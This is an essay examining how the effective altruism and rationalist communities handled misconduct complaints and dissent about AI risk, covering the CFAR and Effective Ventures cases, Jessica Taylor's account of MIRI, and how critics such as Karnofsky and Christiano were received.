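The best-documented complaint is one that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) mishandled in 2018. CFAR itself published most of the record. In January, a former partner of a man who had volunteered for CFAR took allegations of abuse to a panel CFAR had created to hear disputes. The panel's three unpaid members, one of them a CFAR employee, advised against banning him in April, and CFAR's leaders agreed. The panel had left the details out of its report for privacy, and the report did not mention that anyone had alleged abuse.

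In September, three posts on the website Medium described his alleged behaviour in detail. The panel responded by emailing some people in the community about its investigation. It named the complainant and wrongly claimed that the posts contained nothing new. CFAR then provisionally banned the man, disbanded the panel and apologised. In a longer account in March 2019, CFAR described its response to the panel's report as "terribly inadequate" and said it found the allegations credible. CFAR did not include a reply from the man in that account, but said the panel had repeated his stories about himself almost word for word in its report.

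Three volunteers who were not equipped for the task sent a careless email, which was enough to reveal the complainant's identity in a community where so many people knew each other. This could happen without anyone wanting revenge, and the next person with a complaint would have known that it had happened.

Some CFAR staff were friends with the man, which had made him harder to judge. He had lived in a Berkeley group house since 2014 and had described seeking out these friendships to raise his social standing. Staff, including some of his friends, sometimes found him manipulative and kept him away from several events, but they had no consistent policy. In 2017 CFAR let him help at a summer programme for high school students, where he invited a student who was a minor to leave early and join him at the Burning Man festival. The student had decided not to go by the time other staff stepped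 in, and reported no harm. CFAR then barred him from its youth programmes but not from everything else. After his former partner complained, he attended at least two parties that followed CFAR workshops.

CFAR knew of no serious harm from its dealings with him, but many people said they had met him at its events or trusted him more because they had seen him there. In a close network, people treat an invitation as an endorsement, even if the hosts only meant to be friendly. CFAR said it had since made it easier for staff to veto invitations, and concluded that it needed procedures that would work even when somebody was manipulating the people involved. A critic on LessWrong pointed out that the first apology had mentioned neither the man's work for CFAR nor his friendships with its staff, though CFAR must have known about both.

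### Weighing a complaint against work on AI

Some women say that people treated the importance of AI safety as a reason not to complain. The most direct account is from the woman in Huet's article who reported losing job offers. She said others in the community had told her that allegations of misconduct harmed the advancement of AI safety. But she is a single anonymous source, and the people she quoted are anonymous too.

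The evidence in TIME is less direct. The women there said that high-minded goals gave members a moral shield, but this was their interpretation of the culture, not something they had been told. One commenter wrote that Gopalakrishnan's post was "net-negative for solving the problem", though "the problem" may well have meant sexism. The mediator in the San Francisco house was reportedly concerned about the man's career, but could just as easily have had the same concern for a surgeon or a banker.

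There is better evidence that people considered the value of an accused person's work, whatever the field. In August 2022, Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team published a table of the considerations that pulled her team in different directions. A critic on the EA Forum noted that two of its seven rows were about keeping the benefit of the person's work, and thought the team should consider only what the person had done and what response it deserved. The table also included taking culture seriously and acting against bad behaviour, so Wise was describing a trade-off, not an exemption for useful people, and it applied equally to malaria and AI researchers.

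Belief in AI risk could distort that trade-off. Someone who thinks a researcher has lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million can multiply that by eight billion people and credit him with saving 8,000 lives. One woman's complaint may look small by comparison. But the calculation leaves out everyone who stops working on the problem because of him. If he drives away two people who would each have done half as much good, the loss cancels out his contribution. The estimate of his importance is also only a guess, and the people making it may be his friends.

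### Base rates and the reply from the Centre

Wise told TIME that she had received roughly 20 complaints a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to more serious allegations. She acknowledged that sexual harassment had occurred in the community, but doubted that effective altruism was responsible. Some of the people accused had attended one event years earlier and were barely involved. She wondered how anyone could distinguish a problem with the community from one with the Bay Area or with sex.

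Readers cannot tell from her figures whether the rate is high. The 2019 estimate of 6,500 people who were at least moderately active would imply one complaint a year for every 325 people. If victims reported half of all incidents, there would be one incident a year for every 163 people, and if they reported a tenth, one for every 33. The movement had grown by 2023, which would lower all these rates, but Wise was not the only person who heard complaints. To compare the community with others, a researcher would have to ask members and a similar group of outsiders the same survey questions.

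Even if harassment were no more common in these networks than elsewhere, complaining about it could still do more damage to a woman's career. A woman harassed by a well-known AI safety researcher may find that he knows everyone who could hire her, whereas one harassed at a large bank can move to another bank, where the staff have probably never heard of the man. Comparing base rates is a fair way to answer the claim that effective altruism produces unusual amounts of misconduct, but it does not account for this difference.

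Complaint handlers in a small community also have more than one role. In a 2021 email that a commenter later quoted on the Forum, Wise said that people sometimes wanted her impressions of someone they were considering funding, so it was hard to keep complaints separate from what funders heard. This overlap could protect future grantees from a harasser, but it could also discourage people from raising a minor complaint, or one about a friend's employer, because someone might lose their income.

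Wise preferred to restrict people as privately as possible, to protect others while limiting the damage to the accused person's reputation if the complaint was wrong. But a woman whose complaint led to a private ban cannot point to the ban when mutual friends say that nobody believed her.

### Polyamory and the case for mixing work and friendship

Several women told TIME that polyamory was a key reason the community had become hostile to women. They described men with influence over careers recruiting younger women into relationships that made the younger women uncomfortable. TIME also noted that plenty of people, including many women, consented enthusiastically. It found no current data on how common polyamory was in effective altruism. A former data scientist in the movement estimated about 30%, while an anonymous member relayed an estimate of about 60% for the Bay Area.

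Polyamorous members objected to being blamed. In *On Demandingness, Polyamory, and Effective Altruism*, a blogger wrote that the movement already influenced how much money its members gave away, which jobs they took and what they ate, and that letting it decide whom they slept with would bring it closer to a cult. The blogger wanted no flirting at official events and accepted strict limits for grantmakers, executives and community organisers, who should take great care not to have sex with anyone they might have power over. But the blogger considered a house party private even if some guests were effective altruists.

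Commenters on the Forum disagreed about whether polyamory was a risk factor. One blamed the number of people looking for partners, and argued that three people in a closed relationship pose no more of a problem than a married couple. Another replied that polyamory allows people in committed relationships to keep looking. The two positions were close, since both concerned how many people are looking. The gender ratio also matters. Suppose a community has 70 men and 30 women, roughly the balance in effective altruism, and every man who is looking asks one woman out each year. If half the men are looking, the average woman is asked out 1.2 times a year. If all of them are, she is asked out 2.3 times. With 50 men and 50 women, the figures would be 0.5 and 1, so the surplus of men has a slightly larger effect here than doubling the number who are looking. Asking someone out is not misconduct,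 but refusing can feel risky when a few of the men also decide who gets hired.

The anonymous Bay Area woman who wrote about polyamory on the EA Forum agreed with parts of the criticism. She thought newcomers could feel pressure to try it because high-status members did, even if nobody intended this. People new to polyamory also had trouble distinguishing ordinary jealousy from mistreatment, and a bad partner could tell them that their objections proved they were bad at it. She and her partner had agreed not to date each other's close colleagues.

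Six days after the TIME article, Amber Dawn (2023) published the broadest defence of these overlapping ties, *In (mild) defence of the social/professional overlap in EA*. She argued that people choose friends and partners who share their values, and that colleagues who like each other work better and trust each other more. Dawn was a freelancer in London who worked mostly for people in the movement and was dating two effective altruists. She guessed that medieval peasants also farmed, worshipped and drank with the same people. She acknowledged conflicts of interest and the risk of hiring friends over better candidates, but thought that even gently discouraging relationships would prevent good ones from starting.

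Jeff Kaufman replied that some jobs have always restricted whom people can date. A university can forbid professors from dating their students, and a charity can forbid its fundraisers from dating major donors. Amber Dawn thought an employer should instead congratulate the couple and find the junior partner another manager, because a good relationship is harder to find than a good manager. Jack Lewars thought this would fail in a team of five, where the new manager would still report to the boss who was dating the junior partner. He wanted every organisation to adopt a written policy that left people free to date but required them to disclose the relationship promptly and kept them out of decisions about each other's pay. The policy would also allow for professional consequences if someone harassed a colleague outside working hours.

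Lewars's policy would work best inside a single employer. It would not cover many of the ties in the Bay Area, such as a grantee dating someone at her funder's favourite charity, or a job applicant whose former partner lives with the interviewer.

### The Effective Ventures investigation

Owen Cotton-Barratt was one of the men TIME had described without naming. He was a board member of Effective Ventures, the British and American charities that then ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, and resigned on 11 February 2023. The boards hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to investigate his conduct and the community health team's response. They summarised the results the next year in *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health*. The investigators interviewed him, Wise, her manager, another senior figure and several women, and read messages from the time. To protect the women's anonymity,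 the boards kept the full report private and advised readers to give their summary less weight than a detailed one.

The boards found that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, and that this had upset several of them. He had recused himself from at least one professional matter but was inconsistent about acknowledging other conflicts of interest. Some of the women could not easily avoid him, including one who was staying at his house. The boards also found that in at least one case he kept trying to make contact after being asked to stop. He said this last finding confused him, but otherwise accepted that the boards' account was broadly accurate and that his actions had been "wrong and harmful".

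The boards banned him from their activities for two years, required training on sexual misconduct and told their projects to flag any grant application from him. Some people who knew him argued in the comments that he had been clumsy rather than predatory. One critic replied that a skilled manipulator would also have friends to vouch for him. Another commenter thought this went too far, since a character account from someone who knew him well was still some evidence.

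Wise had been his friend. The boards found no clear evidence that the friendship had unduly biased her, but there was no procedure for handing the case to a colleague, which damaged the credibility of her work. Some of the later incidents happened after she had told him that his behaviour was inappropriate. She had also told two people who sat on the boards at some point, but she told one in their role as a staff member at an Oxford research institute and the other as a colleague. She told the full boards about his conduct only after the TIME article.

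This failure is odd in such a closely connected group. Coleman expected people with several roles to use what they learned in one role in the others, but here a board member learned something as a colleague and did not use it in the board role. Discretion between friends can prevent action even when one of the friends has the power to act. Wise apologised and wrote that she should have asked the women for permission to hand over the case or get a second opinion.

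In May 2024, the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, closed an inquiry into the British charity that it had opened because of the collapse of the charity's donor FTX. *Charity Inquiry* (2024) recorded that the trustees' own investigation had found one isolated serious incident and no wider similar problem within the charity, but that complaints needed clearer procedures. This seems at odds with the boards' finding of repeated advances to several women. However, the regulator was concerned with an incident from before Cotton-Barratt became a trustee, and with the charity rather than the movement around it, so its conclusion is little evidence about Berkeley.

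### What had changed by 2026

The boards ordered the community health team to write policies on conflicts of interest and on when to involve senior people. Wise said that caseworkers now got input from each other and from managers on important cases. People who did not want to call could use an anonymous form or anonymous live chat, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community Health & Special Projects* update. These changes address real faults in the earlier handling, but the team's powers are still limited. It often advises on admissions to EA Global but does not decide them, according to the centre's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It also has no authority over a private house or an independent AI safety organisation.

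No published figures show whether people now report misconduct more, or suffer less for reporting it. There are individual accounts on both sides. *My experience with the Community Health team* describes getting help from the team in 2021, before the reforms, and its author was happier to be part of the movement because the team existed.

Frances Lorenz, posting as Fran (2026), wrote in *CEA's response to sexual harassment* that a colleague at the Centre had circulated a document containing a sexualised description of her rape, which had happened outside work. Two independent legal reviews and a settlement followed. Zachary Robinson, the Centre's chief executive, replied that several staff had focused on the concerns the colleague raised in the document, and had made a significant error by failing to identify and investigate its contents. The Centre began an investigation only after Lorenz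 approached its legal team in August 2025, and Robinson accepted that it should have acted sooner. Lorenz has said that she does not believe the managers knowingly enabled harassment, and that the reviewer who heard her appeal found no evidence that they had.

Two years after the TIME article, the Centre, the organisation best known in the movement for hearing complaints, still left an employee to push for an investigation herself. The community health team does not handle personnel complaints from the Centre's own staff, so this case does not directly test its new policies.

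In October 2026, Lorenz announced in *Discrimination in AI safety* that she and two colleagues were collecting reports of harassment and discrimination at AI safety and effective altruist organisations. They had heard many first-hand accounts of missing or ineffective complaint procedures. They plan to ask funders, including Coefficient Giving, to require minimum standards from grantees. A funder could then protect complainants at organisations that the community health team has no power over. But if the complaint is about someone close to the funder, the complainant would again depend on the people she is afraid of offending.

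### From complaints to disagreements about AI

These cases are fairly strong evidence that people who report misconduct in this network can suffer for it, and weaker evidence of deliberate retaliation. Friendships complicated the CFAR and Effective Ventures cases, and both organizations admitted serious failures even though they had good reason to make themselves look better.

The stories of 2023 are only indirect evidence about people who doubt the danger from AI. These doubters depend on the same employers and friends, but they do not threaten anyone's career in the way an accuser does. Suppose an accusation of abuse has a 50% chance of causing a break and an argument about AI timelines has a 2% chance. For the researcher in the earlier worked example who depends on one person, the expected harm is then 800 from the accusation and 32 from the argument. Both percentages are invented, and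 the 2023 stories could help to estimate only the first.

Amber Dawn's account is more useful on this point than any of the accusers', although she was defending the overlap and lived in London. She wrote that for a while she found it hard to think clearly about where she stood on effective altruist ideas because she felt "locked in" to the community in every part of her life, though nobody had threatened her. A coach helped her see that her friendships had become deeper than the shared cause, and that most of her friends would not disown her if she changed her mind. Her fear of the consequences had been affecting her thinking, even though she later estimated that they were mostly imaginary.

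## One researcher's disagreement at MIRI and the replies to her account

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 until June 2017, openly disagreed about AI with the people around her while she was working for some of them. Encouraged by the good reception of Curzi's essay about Leverage, she described those years on LessWrong in October 2021 in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. She answered her critics that December in *Occupational Infohazards*. "Infohazard" is the rationalist term for information that can do harm simply by spreading.

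Taylor shared the basic AI risk view. After a master's degree at Stanford, she turned down a machine learning job at Google and took a lower salary at MIRI because she thought alignment was probably much more important. She disagreed with her colleagues about how soon to expect human-level AI and objected to how secretive they became about it. Her case therefore isn't evidence of how MIRI would have treated an employee who thought AI was harmless.

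### Timelines and secrecy

In early 2017, at a conference on AI in Asilomar, California, another attendee told Taylor that a "short timelines bug" was going around. A prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that human-level AI would arrive in five to fifteen years. Leaders at MIRI and CFAR shortened their timelines too. One person noticed that his estimate only ever moved earlier, and decided to make the whole change at once. This reasoning is sound when the changes come from evidence, because someone who can predict that next year's evidence will move his estimate from 2040 to 2035 should say 2035 now. But if this person's estimate had been moving because his friends' estimates were, changing it all at once would only mean copying them sooner.

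Taylor doubted that human-level AI would come so soon. AI has since advanced fast enough that a range of 2022 to 2032 no longer looks extreme. That progress is relevant to who was right, but it doesn't show whether her colleagues handled her doubts well.

As its leaders' timelines shortened, MIRI became much more secretive. Taylor learned almost nothing about many researchers' projects. Staff were not supposed to ask each other about their research, because anyone on a secret project might have to admit that it existed. Instead, they were to tell Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, what they were working on, and he would put people with similar projects in touch. MIRI also withheld some mathematics about extortion and binding commitments.

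The case for secrecy is that nobody can take back a published idea. If a result might help someone build dangerous AI, publishing it by mistake could do far more harm than withholding it by mistake. Taylor accepted that secrecy could have benefits, but she complained that MIRI constantly encouraged her to consider the harm publication might do without also considering how concealment might do harm, such as by slowing safety research.

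Soares publicly explained the policy of keeping MIRI's results internal unless it decided to release them in November 2018, more than a year after Taylor left. He wrote that researchers had been shying away from ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and that keeping work private by default would let them think more freely. Taylor says the secrecy had almost the opposite effect on her in 2017, making her more anxious about what her own thoughts might do.

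### How people responded to her doubts

Taylor writes that there was "quite a lot of effort" to convince her that human-level AI was coming soon, and that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. She does not say who made most of this effort. Someone in the community told her that if she thought AI was not coming soon, she must believe she was better than Yudkowsky at "meta-rationality", roughly the skill of judging how to reason and whom to trust. She later added that Yudkowsky would strongly reject that way of arguing.

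Some deference to Yudkowsky would have been reasonable, but the person who made the remark was asking her to treat her disagreement as a sign of arrogance. That would have given her a reason to drop it even if her arguments were good.

People also discouraged her when she considered writing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive. They said that a real conversation about timelines among rationalists would bring AI sooner and make it more dangerous. Her forecast of slow progress seems more likely to put investors off than to attract them, so the objection makes more sense as a worry about the replies, in which people might publish their best reasons for expecting fast progress. Taylor later published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was.

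Taylor recalls a related argument in which she suggested persuading DeepMind's researchers to care about alignment, and Yudkowsky and Soares told her this was naive and that it made more sense to compete with DeepMind. Soares later said he had meant that persuasion might take too long, even if it was possible, but Taylor remembered him calling it intractable.

Her two posts describe persuasion that she came to experience as coercive, and rules that made it hard to argue back. Neither describes a dismissal, a pay cut or an eviction over her views on timelines.

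### Arguing against secret evidence

The most important of these difficulties was that Taylor couldn't see the evidence she was supposed to defer to. By her account, Soares told her that the pieces needed to build human-level AI probably already existed and someone only had to put them together. He would not explain how, on the grounds that this would be dangerous, but encouraged her to work it out for herself. She inferred that MIRI already knew of a workable design.

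Soares replied that he had not meant that the pieces were highly likely to exist already, and had not expected either of them to produce a workable design. Several commenters thought he had wanted her to sketch a design that would fail instructively. Taylor maintained that her interpretation was reasonable at the time. She also pointed out that MIRI had reported limited progress in 2020 on the research directions it had started in 2017.

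How much a hint of secret knowledge should change a doubter's estimate depends on how often people would give such hints if they were wrong. Suppose Taylor had put the chance of human-level AI within ten years at 20%. If her colleagues would be twice as likely to hint at secret evidence when AI really was close, the hint should raise her estimate to 33%. If they would be equally likely to hint whether or not AI was close, her estimate should stay at 20%. She would have needed the information they were withholding to tell which case applied.

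Taylor argued that people can sometimes prove they have secret knowledge without giving it away. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, mathematicians used secret methods to win public contests. She wrote that people at MIRI who implied they had such knowledge had not used it to win bets or persuade anyone who disagreed. This is a fair point about timelines, which people can bet on, but it is harder to apply to a design for dangerous AI, since the most convincing demonstration would be to build it.

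### Her ties to the people she disagreed with

Taylor's social life was mostly within the community. One of her most important friendships was with a housemate and grew largely out of a shared interest in psychological self-improvement. She wrote that she therefore had relatively little separation between work and private life, which had advantages and drawbacks. She also became more distant from family and old friends, who did not understand why the work seemed so important.

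Anna Salamon was then the head of CFAR and, according to Taylor, also did a lot of "debugging", a kind of informal coaching to help people find and fix problems in their thinking. When Taylor was struggling with secrecy, MIRI's leaders referred her to Salamon to learn how to keep secrets without too much strain. Taylor did not go, because she did not trust Salamon to put helping her ahead of political loyalties. MIRI could hardly have sent her to an outside therapist instead, because she could not have discussed its secret research with one.

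Taylor does not blame all of her difficulties on these ties.

| What she reports | What she mainly attributes it to | Her own qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to expect AI soon | A shared belief in urgency, and deference to leaders | Yudkowsky would reject the argument from deference |
| Not asking colleagues about research | MIRI's secrecy rules | None |
| Discouragement from publishing a forecast | Fear that open discussion would speed up AI | She published similar work later |
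| Fear that people would think her crazy | Reactions to her unusual ideas about philosophy and the community | Others also called one of her friends crazy for criticising effective altruism |
| Distance from family and old friends | Belief in the importance of the work | Talking to outsiders became easier after she left |
| Fear of violent retaliation | Her own error, which her surroundings reinforced | She would have bet strongly against any real violence |

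She connects her fear of seeming crazy with her more unusual philosophical ideas and with theories that the community itself had serious problems, not with disagreement about timelines. She also says that executives discouraged her from revealing things that would hurt the "brand" of MIRI and CFAR. Someone could face both kinds of pressure while agreeing completely with MIRI about when AI would arrive.

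The secrecy rules did not depend on overlapping ties either. A weapons laboratory can forbid its staff to discuss their work even if none of them live together. Ties like Taylor's may have made the rules harder to bear because she had few outsiders to talk to, but this is an inference. Taylor does not say that her housemate, or any other friend, threatened to end the friendship over timelines.

Some of Taylor's friends did encourage her doubts. The most important was Michael Vassar, who had run MIRI under its earlier name and later became a critic of it. She wrote that he gave her more helpful information in 2017 than anyone else. The pressure to agree and her main source of dissenting ideas thus both came from the same network, which is consistent with the idea that close friends can protect a dissenter.

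According to Taylor, Salamon complained that Vassar was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head", and that people would lose motivation if they could not agree on a leader. Salamon later said she had been concerned about bias, because Vassar encouraged downvotes but not upvotes. Taylor also reported that Soares had been unhappy about Vassar distracting his employees. Soares replied that he had been talking about someone else. Taylor added the correction to her post and said she could not remember who had told her it was Vassar.

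### What Soares and Salamon conceded

Soares began his reply to the October post by wishing Taylor well and praising her research. He believed she was honestly describing her experiences as she remembered them, but he recognised some of the conversations and felt that she had misunderstood him. For example, she had written that he often spoke of a plan in which a limited AI would design the technology to create an emulated human mind. Soares said this was only his best concrete idea and that he was not very confident in it. He also said that when he had used the word "we", he meant humanity rather than MIRI.

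He described regular miscommunications of this kind before she left. If he is right, some of what Taylor heard as instruction may have been speculation. But a manager's speculation can also pressure an employee, especially when she can't check it with colleagues.

Soares also worried that his reply might discourage others from criticising a former employer. He said he would not go through old conversations in detail and did not plan to argue at length. Taylor thanked him, wrote that his sympathy made her feel better, and linked to his comment from her post. This exchange took place four years after she had left, so it shows little about how safe it was to disagree with him as an employee. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that MIRI's leaders cut off anyone who criticised them.

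Salamon's reply, which Taylor quoted in December, conceded more fault. She wrote that at CFAR she had "hoarded information to have more control of people" and had been more manipulative than she let on in choosing what to say, but she maintained that she had not said things she believed were false. She thought colleagues had gone along with it partly because they hoped she was doing something good and partly because it was easier. Her reply supports Taylor's general complaint about leaders withholding information, but it concerns CFAR and does not confirm that anyone at MIRI suppressed a forecast.

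### Alexander's explanation and Taylor's answer

Taylor had a psychotic episode in the autumn of 2017, a few months after leaving MIRI, and spent time in hospital. In October 2021 she linked her illness, and breakdowns among others in the same social circle, to conditions around MIRI and CFAR. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that she had left out the most important connection.

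Alexander wrote that Taylor had belonged to a group around Vassar that regarded ordinary society, MIRI and CFAR as corrupt. He claimed that Vassar had made people paranoid about the two organisations and encouraged them to take drugs. In his view, most, perhaps all, of those who became ill had links to this group or to an offshoot, and MIRI and CFAR were involved mainly because the group recruited from their social network. He acknowledged that he lacked hard evidence for some of this, and Vassar denied it. After they talked, Alexander added that they agreed there had been a cluster of related cases in one part of the network, but that Vassar might not have been a central member of it. He still suspected that some of Vassar's ideas had contributed.

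In December, Taylor replied that she had taken psychedelic drugs before she talked much with Vassar, and had already felt that people around her were behaving harmfully. Two other people who had been ill and knew him well had said publicly that he was not the main cause. She had also heard of two former MIRI employees who became ill without having talked much with him or with the offshoot. Her own list of influences was very long and included her work, her reading and several friends. She thought it made little sense to blame any one person.

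Neither explanation has strong evidence. There were only a handful of cases, the people involved often knew each other, and nobody knows how many would have become ill in other jobs. Alexander's explanation, like Taylor's, involves a tightly connected group whose members took each other's ideas very seriously, but the two disagreed about which part of the network had done the harm.

Alexander's argument is less relevant to her claims about work, because MIRI could have discouraged her from publishing a forecast regardless of what later caused her illness. He did give readers a reason to wonder whether her suspicion of MIRI came partly from friends who already distrusted it, and whether the illness had affected her memory. Soares's corrections and the published secrecy policy are better checks on her account than any theory about Vassar. They largely support what she says about the rules but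 leave more doubt about the conversations.

### A fall from 200 points to 61

Taylor reported that her October post had a score above 200 before Alexander commented. By the time she replied in December, the post's score had fallen to 61 and his comment's score was 382. She inferred that readers thought he had discredited her.

There is a good case that he persuaded them. The post's score fell after he made a specific argument containing information that many readers thought they should have had from the start. Yudkowsky and others called the omission a large oversight, to the point of being misleading. A reader who had upvoted the post because it seemed to explain several breakdowns could reasonably withdraw that vote after hearing a rival explanation. The score also stayed positive.

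But Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute that Taylor was criticising, and Alexander was one of the most popular writers in the community. Some readers may have trusted them without checking, or disliked seeing her criticise people they knew. Votes remain unless readers change them, so Alexander's score would still have included support from people who never saw his later correction. Taylor's December post, which answered him point by point, later had a score of only 41.

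The scores also don't show how many people changed their minds, because established users' votes carry more weight on LessWrong. If a strong vote counts for eight points, someone who switches from a strong upvote to a strong downvote lowers the score by 16. Nine people making that switch would lower it by 144, slightly more than the fall from 200 to 61. The same fall would have taken about 140 new one-point downvotes.

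With Taylor's agreement, LessWrong's staff tried a new voting system on the comments under her December post. Readers could cast one vote for a comment's overall value and another for whether they agreed with it, so they could reward a comment they disagreed with. The staff said that discussions like this one tended to go badly with a single vote. One reader objected that a post about suicide and psychosis was the wrong place for an experiment. The new system could not show why anyone had voted down the October post.

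The fall in score was probably unpleasant, but Taylor did not lose a job or a home over it. By then the dispute was also mostly about illness and Vassar, although her original complaint had been partly about AI timelines. The fall in score is therefore poor evidence of what happens to someone who posts a long timeline.

### Why she does not regret the job

Taylor said nobody pressed her to sign a non-disclosure agreement when she left MIRI, though she wrote that MIRI had pressed people to sign one years earlier during a legal dispute. She was legally freer to speak than many people who leave technology companies. She still wrote little about MIRI in public for four years, by her account largely out of fear. Curzi's essay made it easier for her to write, much as Kuran's theory predicts when one person breaks a silence.

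Taylor also said she was not sad that she had chosen MIRI over Google or academia. In December she wrote that the job had probably been good for her career, had paid substantially more than a university would have, and had let her study interesting questions with very smart people. She thought large companies could also do serious psychological harm, and mentioned a former senior manager at Google whose health seemed worse than her own. Although this was only one acquaintance, and people often make peace with choices they can't undo, Taylor did not think an ordinary employer would clearly have been better for her.

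Some of her strongest criticism is therefore compatible with thinking the job was worth taking. The ties that left her with little life outside the community also gave her friends she could call on, who looked after her at home for about a week when she became ill. She thought they had made mistakes but had done better than most other Berkeley rationalists would have.

### Reassessments in 2025 and 2026

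In July 2025 Benjamin Hoffman argued in *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?* that the community had never properly dealt with Taylor's complaint about a "culture of silencing". He wrote that her complaint, the history of OpenAI and Yudkowsky's pessimism by 2022 should together have made rationalists rethink their whole strategy for AI safety, but that they changed the subject instead. Hoffman is not a neutral judge, since he is a friend of Taylor's and helped care for her in 2017. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he agreed with Hoffman's two other main criticisms, but did not mention this one. Another commenter recalled a review of what had gone wrong at CFAR, with a lot of in-person discussion, but did not remember anyone publishing the results.

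Hoffman also noted that MIRI had relied on Taylor for much of its published research and largely stopped publishing after she left. He presented this as a sign of her importance. The secrecy policy would have reduced publication anyway, so the drop does not show how much MIRI lost when she left.

Taylor had written that most of what people considered bad at Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR. Brennan, who interviewed her for the 2025 essay on troubled rationalist groups, thought CFAR had sometimes blurred management with therapy but had not approached Leverage's level. Brennan also wrote that Yudkowsky surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. Taylor said in the essay that rationalists do hand their thinking over to others, "but not to the typical authorities". Her comment is consistent with her story about the person who invoked Yudkowsky against her, whether or not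 Yudkowsky wanted such deference.

Memory is a problem for everyone in this dispute. In January 2026 a commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* reread their Facebook exchanges with Yudkowsky and another person at MIRI from around 2016 to 2018. The commenter had misremembered important details, and added a warning to treat their own earlier recollections as unreliable. Taylor, Soares and Salamon were all writing about the same period at least four years later.

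Taylor still disagrees with much of the community in public. Davis (2025) published a transcript of an October 2025 conversation between Taylor, Vassar, Davis and the *New York Times* reporter Cade Metz. The group included some of the friends with whom she had doubted MIRI in 2017. Taylor recalled people in 2016 and 2017 talking as if they needed to change their own minds to carry out a special mission to save the world. She thought the atmosphere had since worsened, because many people now promoted a halt to AI and cheered for Yudkowsky's latest book instead of trying to have correct beliefs. She found it hard to take seriously *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of very rapid progress, but she still thought a superintelligent AI could be extremely dangerous.

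## Public disagreement about AI risk: what was penalised and what was rewarded

Taylor published her criticism of MIRI four years after leaving it. Other people have criticised the network's arguments or institutions while they still worked in it or wanted money from it. Some won prizes or received some of the highest scores on LessWrong. Others reported losing friends and mentors, or were afraid to sign their names.

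### Two critics whom LessWrong applauded

Karnofsky (2012) told LessWrong readers in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that withholding money from the Singularity Institute, MIRI's predecessor, would probably help it more than donating would. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, and the institute's supporters had repeatedly pressed him to evaluate it.

Karnofsky thought the institute's plan was dangerous even if carried out as intended. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the institute gave a superhuman AI goals that seemed safe and had 100 outstanding experts check the argument, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct mistakes along the way. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of software, which he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool because it works out the best route and displays it, and the driver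 decides whether to take it. An agent instead carries out whatever action it scores highest. Karnofsky expected a superhuman tool to be extremely useful and much less dangerous than an agent.

Karnofsky had held these doubts for a long time but gave them little weight because he thought he might have misunderstood the subject. He stayed silent out of deference rather than fear, since GiveWell needed nothing from the institute.

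The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and agreed that each complaint was either correct or had not been clearly answered by the institute. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he added that comprehensive changes were under way. The post became the most upvoted article on LessWrong, according to the Alignment Forum's page on Karnofsky. One reader remarked that many of its points had long been present there without being fully voiced, so some of the votes probably came from people who already agreed.

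Karnofsky went on to run Open Philanthropy, and Muehlhauser went to work there. But by then Karnofsky had moved much closer to the institute's view. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, he included the importance of risks from advanced AI. In a passage that a commenter later quoted on LessWrong, he named Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt as the technical advisers he had talked to most about AI, and called them close friends. He warned that they were not a representative sample and that relying on them too heavily was risky. Friendship may have helped to persuade him, but there is no sign that he changed his mind for fear of losing anything. When Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025, Karnofsky thought humanity was handling the arrival of human-level AI about as badly as possible. His career is therefore only weak evidence that the network rewards people who go on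 disagreeing with it.

The other celebrated critic was Paul Christiano. In June 2022 Yudkowsky posted a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and Christiano replied two weeks later with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, perhaps soon, but he rejected much of the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's near-certainty. For example, he thought Yudkowsky had conflated two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical attempt, and that they can learn nothing useful from weaker systems before then.

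LessWrong readers rewarded Christiano's direct attack on the arguments of the site's founder, Yudkowsky, almost as highly as Yudkowsky's original list. The reply had a score of 898 and the list had 929. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* lists the reply third in the site's later vote on the best posts of 2022, behind two posts by Yudkowsky.

Christiano was already one of the best-known researchers in the field and ran his own organisation. Another reader complained that nearly everyone, except perhaps regular participants like Christiano, had learned from Yudkowsky's manner to keep quiet even if they thought they had a solution.

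### Prizes for disagreement

Funders have also paid people to disagree with them. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran an AI Worldviews Contest on how soon human-level AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. It gave a total of $225,000 to six entries.

One $50,000 prize went to an essay by Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish, who argued that long-term interest rates were far too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI within 30 years. People who expect to become very rich or die soon have little reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them much higher rates. The other prize went to an essay by Quintin Pope, who argued against the idea that AI's abilities might suddenly outrun its alignment, as human abilities had outrun what evolution selected for. He attributed the human leap to culture and thought AI training had no equivalent.

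David Wheaton won $37,500 for arguing that ordinary training had less than a 1% chance of producing a model that only pretends to share its makers' goals. Zach Freitas-Groff won the same amount for using historical comparisons to set a starting estimate of the danger. The two $25,000 prizes went to Michael Cohen and Alex Bates. Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people was probably safe. Bates argued that properly accounting for uncertainty made a fairly safe future more likely than the usual averages suggested.

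Yudkowsky thought the results showed a bias because, by his account, all the money went to arguments for later timelines and lower risk. But an impartial panel could have produced the same pattern. If 80% of the strongest entries argued that way, there would be a 26% chance that six winners picked at random from them all did. If only half did, the chance would be 1.6%. Open Philanthropy wrote that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners, and that an essay could be useful without being wholly persuasive.

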